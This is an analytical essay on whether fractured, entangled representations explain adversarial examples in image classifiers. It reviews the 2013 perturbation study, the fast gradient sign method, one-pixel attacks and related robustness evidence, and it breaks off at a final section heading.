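# Do fractured representations explain adversarial examples in image classifiers?

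## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "dump truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure tunes their adjustable numbers, called weights, on labelled pictures. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described how someone who knows the network can change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have not settled on a cause. In 2025 the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, of the company Lila Sciences, attributed this weakness to disorder in the way networks encode what they have learned. His proposal is hard to test, partly because several of its terms are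 still loosely defined.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 values between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three values per pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sums, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The pattern of activity in the middle layers, together with the weights that produce it, is the network's representation of its input. A feature is a property of the input that this pattern encodes, such as a curved stroke or a patch of fur, often as a direction in the space of possible activity.

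The last layer produces one score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 4 for "cow", 2 for "horse" and 1 for "dump truck" become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer although the correct answer has not changed. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l. They required every value of x + r to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. Later work more often fixes a limit in advance and asks whether any perturbation within it changes the classifier's answer. *Representational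 Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) writes this limit as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ε is the budget. Neither formula includes the condition that the correct answer stays the same. Keeping the perturbation small is meant to ensure this, on the assumption that a tiny change cannot alter what the image shows.

The size of a change to an image depends on how it is measured. L0 counts the values that change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. Suppose an attacker shifts all 784 pixel values in an image of a digit by 0.1. The L0 size is 784, the L2 size is 2.8 and the L∞ size is 0.1. If the attacker changes one pixel from black (0) to white (1), all three sizes are 1. The single-pixel change is smaller than the first change under L2 but ten times larger under L∞.

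Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. A network may therefore look robust only because the attacks tried were weak. Ismalej and colleagues attacked an undefended digit classifier in two ways at the same nominal ε. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points under an attack that moved every pixel by the full ε, and by less than 6 points under one that moved only the most sensitive pixel that far.

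### Fractured, entangled and superposed

Stanley's proposal takes its terms from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), a position paper he co-wrote. A representation is fractured when separate mechanisms handle one concept that a single shared mechanism could handle. The paper gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which gave the right total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. A representation is entangled when functions that should be independent influence one another, as in an image generator where the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

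A fractured entangled representation (FER) has both faults. Kumar and colleagues compare it to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted slightly different copies of one routine into many files. Its ideal opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), is like a program that defines each function once and keeps unrelated functions apart.

Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a simple example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. The function y = |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A network built by hand on that identity encodes the symmetry, and a single weight sets the slope k. Changing that weight gives y = k|x|, which is still symmetric. A network that learns the same curve from sample points usually matches them without encoding the symmetry. Changing one of its weights distorts the curve irregularly, and outside the range of the training points the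 network stops following |x|. However, the same points between −1 and 1 also fit a repeating triangle wave, which has its own tidy representation. Data can therefore have more than one unified factored representation (UFR), and which is best may depend on what the experimenter had in mind.

In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature adds a false signal, called interference, to others that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit this interference. Superposition resembles entanglement, since unrelated features disturb each other, but not fracture. A network can have superposition without fracture if it stores every concept exactly once but packs them into too few dimensions, and fracture without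 superposition if it stores five copies of one concept in directions that do not overlap.

Stanley and his co-authors have described the relation between superposition and FER differently in different papers. Kumar and colleagues call superposition a likely consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), again including Stanley, are more cautious. They decline to claim that FER goes together with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things, a tendency that superposition can produce. Evidence about superposition therefore bears at most on the entangled half of FER, and even that connection has to be argued for.

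### What Stanley said

The claim about adversarial examples comes from *EP 316 Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem* (2025), an episode of the Jim Rutt Show podcast released on 8 August. The host, Jim Rutt, recalled experiments in which adjusting a few pixels changed a classifier's answer from "cow" to "dump truck". He asked whether this happened because the network relied on a heap of cancellations and add-ons rather than a principled structure. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, which neither man has revised, Stanley thought such errors were related to this lack of structure and called them a "symptom" of fracture and entanglement. He added that Rutt had in effect proposed the hypothesis that networks with a UFR will suffer less from adversarial examples, and that this "remains to be shown".

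Kumar and colleagues do not claim that fractured entangled representation (FER) explains adversarial examples, and they make no other argument about them in the paper's main text or appendices. They compared networks that produce the same image using very different internal representations, and argued that FER may harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning. The closest they come to the claim is to raise the open question of how far FER underlies known problems such as unreliability and poor performance on unfamiliar data.

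On a weak reading of Stanley's remark, FER makes networks easier to fool than they would otherwise be, but other causes may contribute as much or more. On a strong reading, FER is the reason adversarial examples exist. The word "symptom" leans towards the strong reading, but a symptom can have more than one cause, and it would be unfair to hold Stanley to either reading of an off-the-cuff answer.

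He also did not spell out a mechanism, but Rutt's picture of cancellations suggests one. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, have equal values in every training picture. Then the scores (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 + 50(a − b) are equal on all of those pictures. Raising a alone by 0.02, a change hardly anyone would notice, increases the first score by 0.01 and the second by 1.01, because the large terms 50a and −50b no longer cancel. A network that builds its answers from many special cases might contain many such terms. But the formula has no hidden layers and no concepts to split up, so large cancelling terms can also arise without FER.

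### "Discontinuity" means steepness

In the same answer, Stanley spoke of bizarre discontinuities in a network's "belief space". This informal term most naturally means the set of probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes. Szegedy and colleagues had used similar language in 2013, when they called the mappings that networks learn "fairly discontinuous".

When people call a classifier "discontinuous", they mean that its probabilities change very steeply. The word is literally wrong, because every layer of a standard network is a continuous function, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous, so the probabilities never jump. Only the top label jumps, at the point where one probability overtakes another, and that happens in every classifier that gives more than one answer.

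The local Lipschitz constant measures this. For an image x and a neighbourhood of radius ε, it is the largest change of output per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ / ‖r‖, over all r with 0 < ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here φ stands for the network's scores. If the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m, a perturbation that stays within the neighbourhood must have a length of at least m/(2L) to change the answer, because each unit of length can lower the highest score by at most L and raise another by at most L. In the softmax example, "cow" leads "horse" by 2, so the minimum length is 1 if L = 1 and 0.01 if L = 100.

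Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, can amplify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying all eight gives roughly 790,000 for the whole network, leaving aside its normalisation steps. A small enough total would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove they exist, because the direction that one layer amplifies most need not line up with the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

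Steepness therefore describes the weakness more exactly but does not yet explain it. To explain it, FER would have to account for why the slopes are so steep, and why they are steep in directions that people ignore.

### Four tests

Adversarial examples depend only on how a network maps inputs to outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same adversarial examples, even if their internal representations differ. FER can therefore matter here only if networks with and without it give different outputs for slightly altered images, even when they agree on the originals. Four kinds of finding would bear on whether they do.

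1. Cleaner networks are harder to fool at equal accuracy. This is the prediction that Stanley endorsed. The condition about accuracy is essential, because a classifier that always answers "cow" is impossible to fool and useless. Szegedy and colleagues' own figures contain a milder case. A simple digit classifier whose weights they had forced to stay very small needed more than twice the average distortion that their accurate networks did, but it got 20 per cent of test digits wrong where those networks got under 2 per cent wrong. Lehman and Stanley supply a good model for the experiment. They took networks that fit the same target through different representations, trained them further on part of the data, and found that those with a UFR forgot less of the rest. Replace forgetting with an attack, and drawing networks with classifiers, and one has the test. The harder part is to say which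 of two classifiers is cleaner. Stanley conceded in the interview that FER has no good general measure, and Sheppard and colleagues were still asking for better ones in November 2026.

2. Networks made robust become cleaner. Here the experimenter works in the other direction, usually with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples made against it. A positive result would be weaker evidence than it looks, since the training might bring about robustness and tidiness separately. Gorton and Lewis tried both directions in toy models, where they could set the amount of superposition. In a real image classifier they could change only the robustness, because nobody had a way to control superposition there. The measure of cleanliness also has to be independent of the measure of robustness. Among 45 adversarially trained digit classifiers, Ismalej and colleagues found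 that the training method with the smallest loss of accuracy under its own attack was also the one whose internal representations moved furthest under attack at the larger budgets.

3. Knowledge of the tangle predicts which perturbations work. If FER causes the weakness, a researcher who can see which features overlap, or which fragments share a job, should be able to write down a damaging perturbation in advance. It should do more harm than others of equal size, and it should look like the ones that attack algorithms find. This comes closest to testing a mechanism. It needs one safeguard. Anyone with full access to a network can compute which pixels move its output most, whatever the cause, so the prediction has to come from the structure of the representation alone.

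4. Fragility disappears where nothing is tangled. Only the strong reading of the claim needs this to hold. A single system that has no fractured or entangled representation, and that tiny perturbations still mislead, would show that FER is not the only source of adversarial examples. A classifier with no hidden layers is an obvious candidate, since it has no intermediate representation to tangle. Such a case would leave the weak reading standing. If cleaner networks turned out to be just as easy to fool at equal accuracy, the weak reading would be in trouble too.

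## The first imperceptible perturbations, 2013 to 2015

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, contains evidence on Stanley's proposal because it reports successful attacks on both deep networks and classifiers with no hidden layers. A year later, three researchers at Google proposed that a classifier adds up thousands of small effects, and that an attacker can make them all push the result in the same direction. This explanation does not involve tangled representations.

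### The search for the smallest misleading change

For a neural network it is hard to find the exact shortest perturbation r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum of two costs instead:

c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the classifier gives label l a high probability, and c sets how heavily distortion counts. The researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to lower the sum by adjusting all the pixels together, and they searched over values of c for a small r that produced the wanted label. L-BFGS does not always find the smallest such r, so the published distortions may be larger than necessary.

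Szegedy et al. (2013) attacked AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, several small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, and a car detector built on a network of about a billion weights that had learned from unlabeled YouTube images. In every network, they found a change that caused a misclassification for every image they tried. They measured the size of each change by squaring the change to each pixel value, averaging over the image and taking the square root (the root mean square). For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

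The digit classifiers needed larger changes:

| Digit classifier | Hidden layers | Test error | Average smallest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 0 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 0 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 0 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 units | 2 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

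Random noise caused far fewer errors. Noise of size 0.1 caused none in the two networks with two hidden layers, although it was larger than the perturbations that fooled them every time. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its size.

Two comparisons in the table bear on fractured entangled representation (FER). The first linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers (discussed below). Fooling the autoencoder took a third to a half more distortion than fooling those networks, though its accuracy was nearly the same. Its hidden layer had learned to reconstruct digits using few active units at a time, and the researchers did not retune it for classification. This may hint that cleaner features make networks harder to fool, as Stanley expects, but the autoencoder is a single network that also differed in depth, and nobody measured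 how clean its features were.

### Transfer between networks

If each network's representation were tangled in its own accidental way, a perturbation that exploits the tangling in one network should have little effect on another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then showed the other networks a set of altered test digits, all of which had fooled one network.

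The smallest distortions that fooled one network transferred only weakly to others. A network of the same design trained on the other half of the data got 5.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong, compared with 2.1 per cent of the originals. A network with different layer sizes trained on the same half got 26 per cent of the altered digits wrong. When the researchers enlarged the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, these error rates rose to 43 and 98 per cent, while random noise of that size caused under 3 per cent errors in both networks.

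The smallest perturbations seem to depend a good deal on the particular network, while slightly larger ones exploit something that networks share. Random accidents of training would not be enough to explain the shared part, but FER could still explain it if training on the same data gives different networks similarly entangled representations.

Adversarial examples transferred better from deep networks to a linear classifier than in the other direction. Digits altered to fool the two networks with two hidden layers raised the weakly penalised linear classifier's error rate from about 7 per cent to 29 and 38 per cent, while digits altered to fool the linear classifier caused error rates of only 2 and 4 per cent in those networks.

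### Mixed units in the same paper

The first of the paper's two findings is about representations. Researchers at the time often interpreted a single unit by collecting the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and then for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. The units and the random directions both gave groups of images with an obvious common property, such as a round stroke at the top of a digit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units have no special status.

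Mixed representations and adversarial examples have therefore appeared together in the literature from the start. But Szegedy and colleagues did not derive one from the other or check whether networks with more mixed units are easier to fool.

The first finding also has a weakness, which is that people readily see themes in random collections. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a reading-group commentary, makes this point with the example of random word lists in which people found a theme like "related to motel service". A fair control would measure how much meaning people see in a random set of digits.

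Even if individual units do respond to more than one feature, the features need not be entangled. Suppose a layer has two units and encodes two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units respond to both features, but changing one feature does not change how the layer encodes the other.

### Why a large bound does not show a steep network

The limit of roughly 790,000 for AlexNet comes from multiplying the limits for its individual layers. Szegedy and colleagues took each layer's limit to be the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Replacing negative values with zero does not raise that limit, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

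Such a product can greatly overstate how much a network amplifies a change. Suppose the first layer multiplies input a by 10 and input b by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the resulting values by 0.1 and 10, respectively. Each layer can amplify a change tenfold, so the bound is 100. But for positive inputs, the two layers together return a and b unchanged, so the true amplification is 1.

Later work on tighter bounds starts from this problem. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product "overly conservative", partly because it ignores that common activation functions only have slopes between 0 and 1. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares the product with a lower bound measured on a finite sample of inputs. The 2014 commentary objects instead that the bound is global. A network could be very steep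 in a region that contains no photographs but gentle around every real one.

The attacks give a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size AlexNet takes, has 150,528 values, so a root-mean-square change of 0.0065 has a Euclidean length of about 2.5. If the correct class led by 10 points and a perturbation of that length overturned it, the constant must have been at least 10/(2 × 2.5) = 2, and it could have been as high as 790,000. The digit perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of 0.058, have a length of only 1.6. The ImageNet perturbations are longer but invisible because they are spread over nearly 200 times as many values. With enough pixels, an invisible change can therefore alter the classification even if the slope is not enormous.

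### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to make a classifier fragile when its input has many dimensions, and that most networks consist of nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. This contradicted earlier explanations. Szegedy and colleagues had speculated that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary images, and others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

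Take a linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. An attacker may change each of the d inputs by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, which moves the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Every term is positive, so none cancel. Let ε be 1/255, a single step of an 8-bit pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 inputs, and one of 224 by 224 has d = 150,528, 49 times as many. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, their sizes add up to about 31 for the small image and 1,505 for the large one. Multiplying by ε gives a change in score of 0.12 for the small image and 5.9 for the large one. In the earlier softmax example, "cow" led "horse" by 2 points, so a shift of 5.9 would be more than enough to change the answer.

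That calculation keeps the weights the same size while the image grows, which is unrealistic. As Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out, typical weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d as a layer gets more inputs. The shift then grows with √d:

| Shift in the score for ε = 1/255 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
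|---|---|---|
| Attack, weights of size 0.01 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Attack, weights of size 1/√d | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Random signs, weights of size 1/√d (typical shift) | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With the correction, 49 times as many inputs make the attack 7 times as strong. Random noise does so little harm because its signs are random and most of the small effects cancel, as the last row shows.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, so the shift need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling either classifier on 99 per cent of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a different result with small convolutional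 networks. They enlarged photographs from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and vulnerability rose with √d while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Stronger regularisation, in the form of a penalty on steep slopes during training, weakened the effect and finally removed it. Tanay and Griffin had also regularised their linear classifier, by penalising large weights, so the two results may be compatible.

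Newer evidence suggests that resolution does affect how easily networks are fooled in practice. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same photographs at several resolutions. For one adversarially trained network that identifies vegetable seeds, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell from about 0.016 at 64 pixels a side to 0.007 at 400. They do not settle whether the cause is the networks' architecture or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data.

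### The fast gradient sign method

For a deep network there is no single weight vector w, but one can calculate how steeply the training cost J rises with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues put this gradient in the place of w:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. Each pixel's value goes up or down by exactly ε. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs much less computation than the repeated optimisation used in 2013.

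On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layer got 99.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4 per cent wrong, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. The error rate of a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network got 87 per cent wrong at ε = 0.1.

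These digit perturbations are easy to see. A shift of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has a length of 7, about four times the length of the 2013 perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size by arguing that MNIST pixels encode little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of only 0.007 to make GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph.

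Their theory would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If a perturbation's effect depends mainly on its direction, and networks trained on the same task learn roughly similar weights, one perturbation should cause many of them to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network and tested the softmax classifier on them. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A much less linear classifier, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

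The same paper reports an experiment that bears on FER, although it was designed for another purpose. The experiment averaged twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, which should dilute any quirks peculiar to one network. The group still misclassified 91.1 per cent of examples designed to attack the whole group and 87.9 per cent of those designed to attack a single member, so most of what makes these networks fragile is common to all twelve.

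### How linear are deep networks?

The strict form of the linear explanation fails for deep networks. A network whose units replace negative values with zero is made of many linear pieces, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where these pieces meet along a line between two images. Under the strict explanation, an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart would lie on the same piece, but the line between them crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The slopes along that line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250 per cent on average.

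A looser version of the linear explanation holds up better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked networks with changes of at most 0.5 per cent of the pixel range and found that the average size of the gradient closely predicted vulnerability, whichever method they had used to train the network. But according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), less linear classifiers are not more robust. Attacks that make a large change to a single pixel also need another explanation, because they do not add up many small effects.

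### A classifier with no hidden concepts

Test 4 was whether fragility disappears when nothing is tangled. The logistic regression for 3s and 7s computes a single weighted sum of the pixels. It has no hidden layer in which a concept could be split among several mechanisms, so it has nothing to fracture, but pixel changes small enough to leave the digits readable still fool it almost every time. The weakly penalised linear classifier of 2013 is better evidence, because it failed at the same distortion as the deep networks. This is fairly decisive against the strong reading of Stanley's remark, but it doesn't rule out the weak one.

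Tanay and Griffin doubted that linear classifiers suffer from the same phenomenon as deep networks. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet look like faint noise. But this comparison changes the images as well as the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues needed almost equal distortions to fool linear and deep classifiers on MNIST, so the visibility probably has more to do with the dataset than with linearity. The difference in pattern is harder to dismiss, and it may mean that deep networks have additional weaknesses that linear classifiers lack.

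A defender of the proposal can reply that a linear classifier may still mix unrelated evidence, because its one sum can give weight to pixel patterns that have nothing to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. The idea that such weights do harm has good support. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* treats the case where the correct answer is itself a linear function of the input.

This textbook (2024) shows that adversarial examples exist if the classifier's weights point in a very different direction from the true weights, even when the classifier separates the classes by a wider margin than the true function does.

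Tanay and Griffin describe how such weights can arise without any loss of accuracy, through what they call boundary tilting. If the training images hardly vary in some direction, the classifier can give that direction a large weight and still classify almost every ordinary image as before. In one of their calculations, the images' variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the answer for only 0.2 per cent of images. The score with the term 50(a − b), used earlier to illustrate Rutt's "cancellations", is an extreme case.

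Linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues' argument suggests. Linear classifiers with well-aligned weights can be safe from them. Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half is noise and whose right half is either black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its answer was to repaint the right half, which changes the correct answer too. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found something similar in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using a purely linear network with one hidden layer. Once that layer was wide enough to give each class its own perpendicular direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

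Misaligned weights hardly count as "entangled", though, because entanglement requires at least two functions. The logistic regression computes only one score. A ten-class linear classifier computes ten, but each has its own weights, so changing the weights for "3" does not affect the score for "7". Superposition does not apply either, because ten classes fit easily into 784 dimensions. The scores share only their input pixels. If that counted as entanglement, every image classifier would be entangled, and the term could not explain why some are easier to fool than others.

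## Single-pixel changes and stripes labelled as a school bus

Stanley illustrated his point with a single pixel that turns a line into a school bus. The example seems to merge two separate results. In 2017, researchers in Japan made classifiers mislabel photographs by changing one pixel. Three years earlier, researchers in the United States had generated abstract patterns that a network labelled with high confidence as everyday objects. The best known is a set of yellow and black stripes labelled as a school bus. The one-pixel attack shows how little a real photograph has to change before a classifier mislabels it. The stripes were not made by altering a photograph, so they show only that a network can give very high probabilities to images unlike anything in its training data.

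### The search for one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited how many pixels an attacker may change but not by how much. For an image x and a wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation e that gives that class the highest probability:

maximise f_wrong(x + e), with ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

L0 counts pixels here, so a new colour for one pixel is one change even though it alters three values.

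The search method, differential evolution, improves a population of guesses. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The search begins with 400 random guesses. For each of them it makes a new guess by combining three members of the population picked at random:

new guess = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If a, b and c have the pixel in columns 10, 20 and 14, the new guess has it in column 13. The same formula sets the row and the colours. The new guess replaces the old one only if it results in a higher probability for the wrong class. As the surviving guesses become more alike, b − c shrinks and the search becomes finer. The search stops after at most 100 rounds. The attacker needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

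Su and colleagues attacked three networks that sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 32 pixels by 32, into ten classes. The table gives the share of images whose label changed to any wrong class:

| Attack and test images | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel search, Kaggle version | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Random one-pixel changes, Kaggle version | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
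| One-pixel search, original version | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The paper's headline figure of 67.97 per cent is the average of the first row, which uses the Kaggle version of the test set. That version includes blurred, rotated and clipped images and some with stray bad pixels, and the researchers also attacked images that the networks already got wrong. When they used the original test images and attacked only those that the networks classified correctly, the average fell to about 30 per cent. The lower figure is fairer here because an adversarial example has to start from a correctly classified image.

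Random pixel changes altered the label surprisingly often on two of the networks. The significance of this result depends on the number of tries, which the paper gives as 100 per image in one sentence and 80,000 in another. If 100 is right, pixels that can change the label are common.

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet with only 105 photographs and changed the label of 16.04 per cent of them, or about 17 images. They did not enlarge the search, although these photographs have about 50 times as many pixels to try. The winning wrong class had an average probability of 22.91 per cent. The attack only lowered the probability of the correct class, and the rest was spread thinly over the other 999 classes, so AlexNet lost confidence in the correct label more than it gained confidence in a wrong one.

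One-pixel changes usually caused less odd mistakes than labelling stripes a school bus. They could often change the label from cat to dog, but hardly ever from cat to car. When the researchers chose the wrong class in advance, they succeeded in only 3 to 6 per cent of attempts on the original test images. There were exceptions, such as a photograph of a dog for which different one-pixel changes produced each of the other nine labels, all with nearly 100 per cent confidence.

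### A small number of pixels, but not a small change

A one-pixel change is the smallest possible under L0 but can be the largest possible under L∞. The table compares it with a change of 8/255 to every value, a common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. In the table, L0 again counts single values.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed fully in all three channels | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
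| 8/255 in every value, 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 8/255 in every value, 224 × 224 image | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

On a CIFAR image, the one-pixel change and the spread-out change are almost the same length. On the larger image, the one-pixel change is a seventh as long as the spread-out change, so an attacker would have to fully change about 50 pixels to match it.

The length of √3 ≈ 1.73 is an upper limit. A mid-grey pixel, for example, can change by only 0.5 in each channel. In Su and colleagues' successful attacks on the three CIFAR networks, the average change per channel was between 123 and 145 on the 255-step scale, or a length of at least 0.84 to 0.98. For AlexNet it was 158, or a length of at least 1.07. The 2013 attack on AlexNet needed an average length of about 2.5, so the successful one-pixel changes may have been shorter. But they worked on only about one photograph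 in six, presumably those where the correct class scored only slightly higher than another class.

These lengths matter for Stanley's talk of "discontinuities". If the correct class leads by 5 points and a perturbation of length 1 overturns that lead, the local Lipschitz constant must be at least 5/(2 × 1) = 2.5, which is not a very steep slope. A one-pixel attack looks like a jump because people count the changed pixels and pay little attention to how much that one pixel's value changed.

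The distance also makes the effect hard to predict from the slope at the starting point. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) states that single-pixel moves "are not small". It takes an attack in which some pixels have already changed and compares the gradient's prediction of how each additional pixel will change the correct class's lead with the actual change. On five ImageNet networks the correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the size of the predicted effect was practically useless. On a standard CIFAR-10 network it was −0.09. The linear explanation therefore does not cover these attacks, as Su and colleagues had also argued. But this doesn't favour fractured entangled representation (FER) in particular, since a network's output can curve for many reasons.

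### How one pixel affects the later layers

Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, looked inside the networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over its input, and each grid produces a feature map that records how strongly every position responded. Vargas and Su ran the original and the altered image through the network and subtracted the feature maps from each other. For layer i, their "propagation map" keeps the largest difference at each position:

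PMᵢ = maxₖ |FMᵢ,ₖ − FM′ᵢ,ₖ|

FMᵢ,ₖ is the k-th feature map for the original image, and FM′ᵢ,ₖ is the same map for the altered image. A second version averages over the maps instead of taking the maximum.

They applied this to a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, using CIFAR-10 images. In a successful attack, the disturbance began as a small spot, spread from layer to layer and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. This might look like entanglement, since changing one pixel disturbed so much of the map.

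The failed attacks are evidence against that reading. In one, the disturbance faded before the last layer. In two others, it spread about as strongly as in the successful attack, yet the label stayed the same. Confidence in the correct class fell from 99 to 52 per cent in one of these two cases and only from 100 to 99 per cent in the other. Successful and failed attacks looked much the same when averaged over all feature maps.

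Some spreading is inevitable in any network of this type. A three-by-three grid of weights passes a disturbance on to neighbouring positions, so after ten such layers one pixel can influence an area 21 positions wide, even if the network keeps all its concepts separate. Propagation maps show where the activity changes and by how much, but not which features it belongs to. To connect the attack with entanglement, one would have to show that the pixel activates a feature, such as one for cars, because that feature overlaps with another.

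Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They took every successful attack from 5,000 images (1,638 on the ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet, an older and smaller network) and applied the same colour change to a different pixel in the same image. At a random pixel, the change worked in 3.1 per cent of cases on the ResNet and 4.9 per cent on LeNet. At one of the eight adjacent pixels, it worked in 31.3 per cent of cases on the ResNet and 33.1 per cent on LeNet.

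They concluded that the weak spots are receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed into a neuron, rather than single pixels or single neurons. This seems plausible because a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere, so moving the changed pixel by one place mostly moves its effects by one place. The two networks' rates are also very similar, even though the original attack succeeded on 33 per cent of images for the ResNet and 59 per cent for LeNet. The convolutional design probably does more to make neighbouring pixels interchangeable than accidents in how each network learned its features do.

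### Few-pixel attacks on newer classifiers

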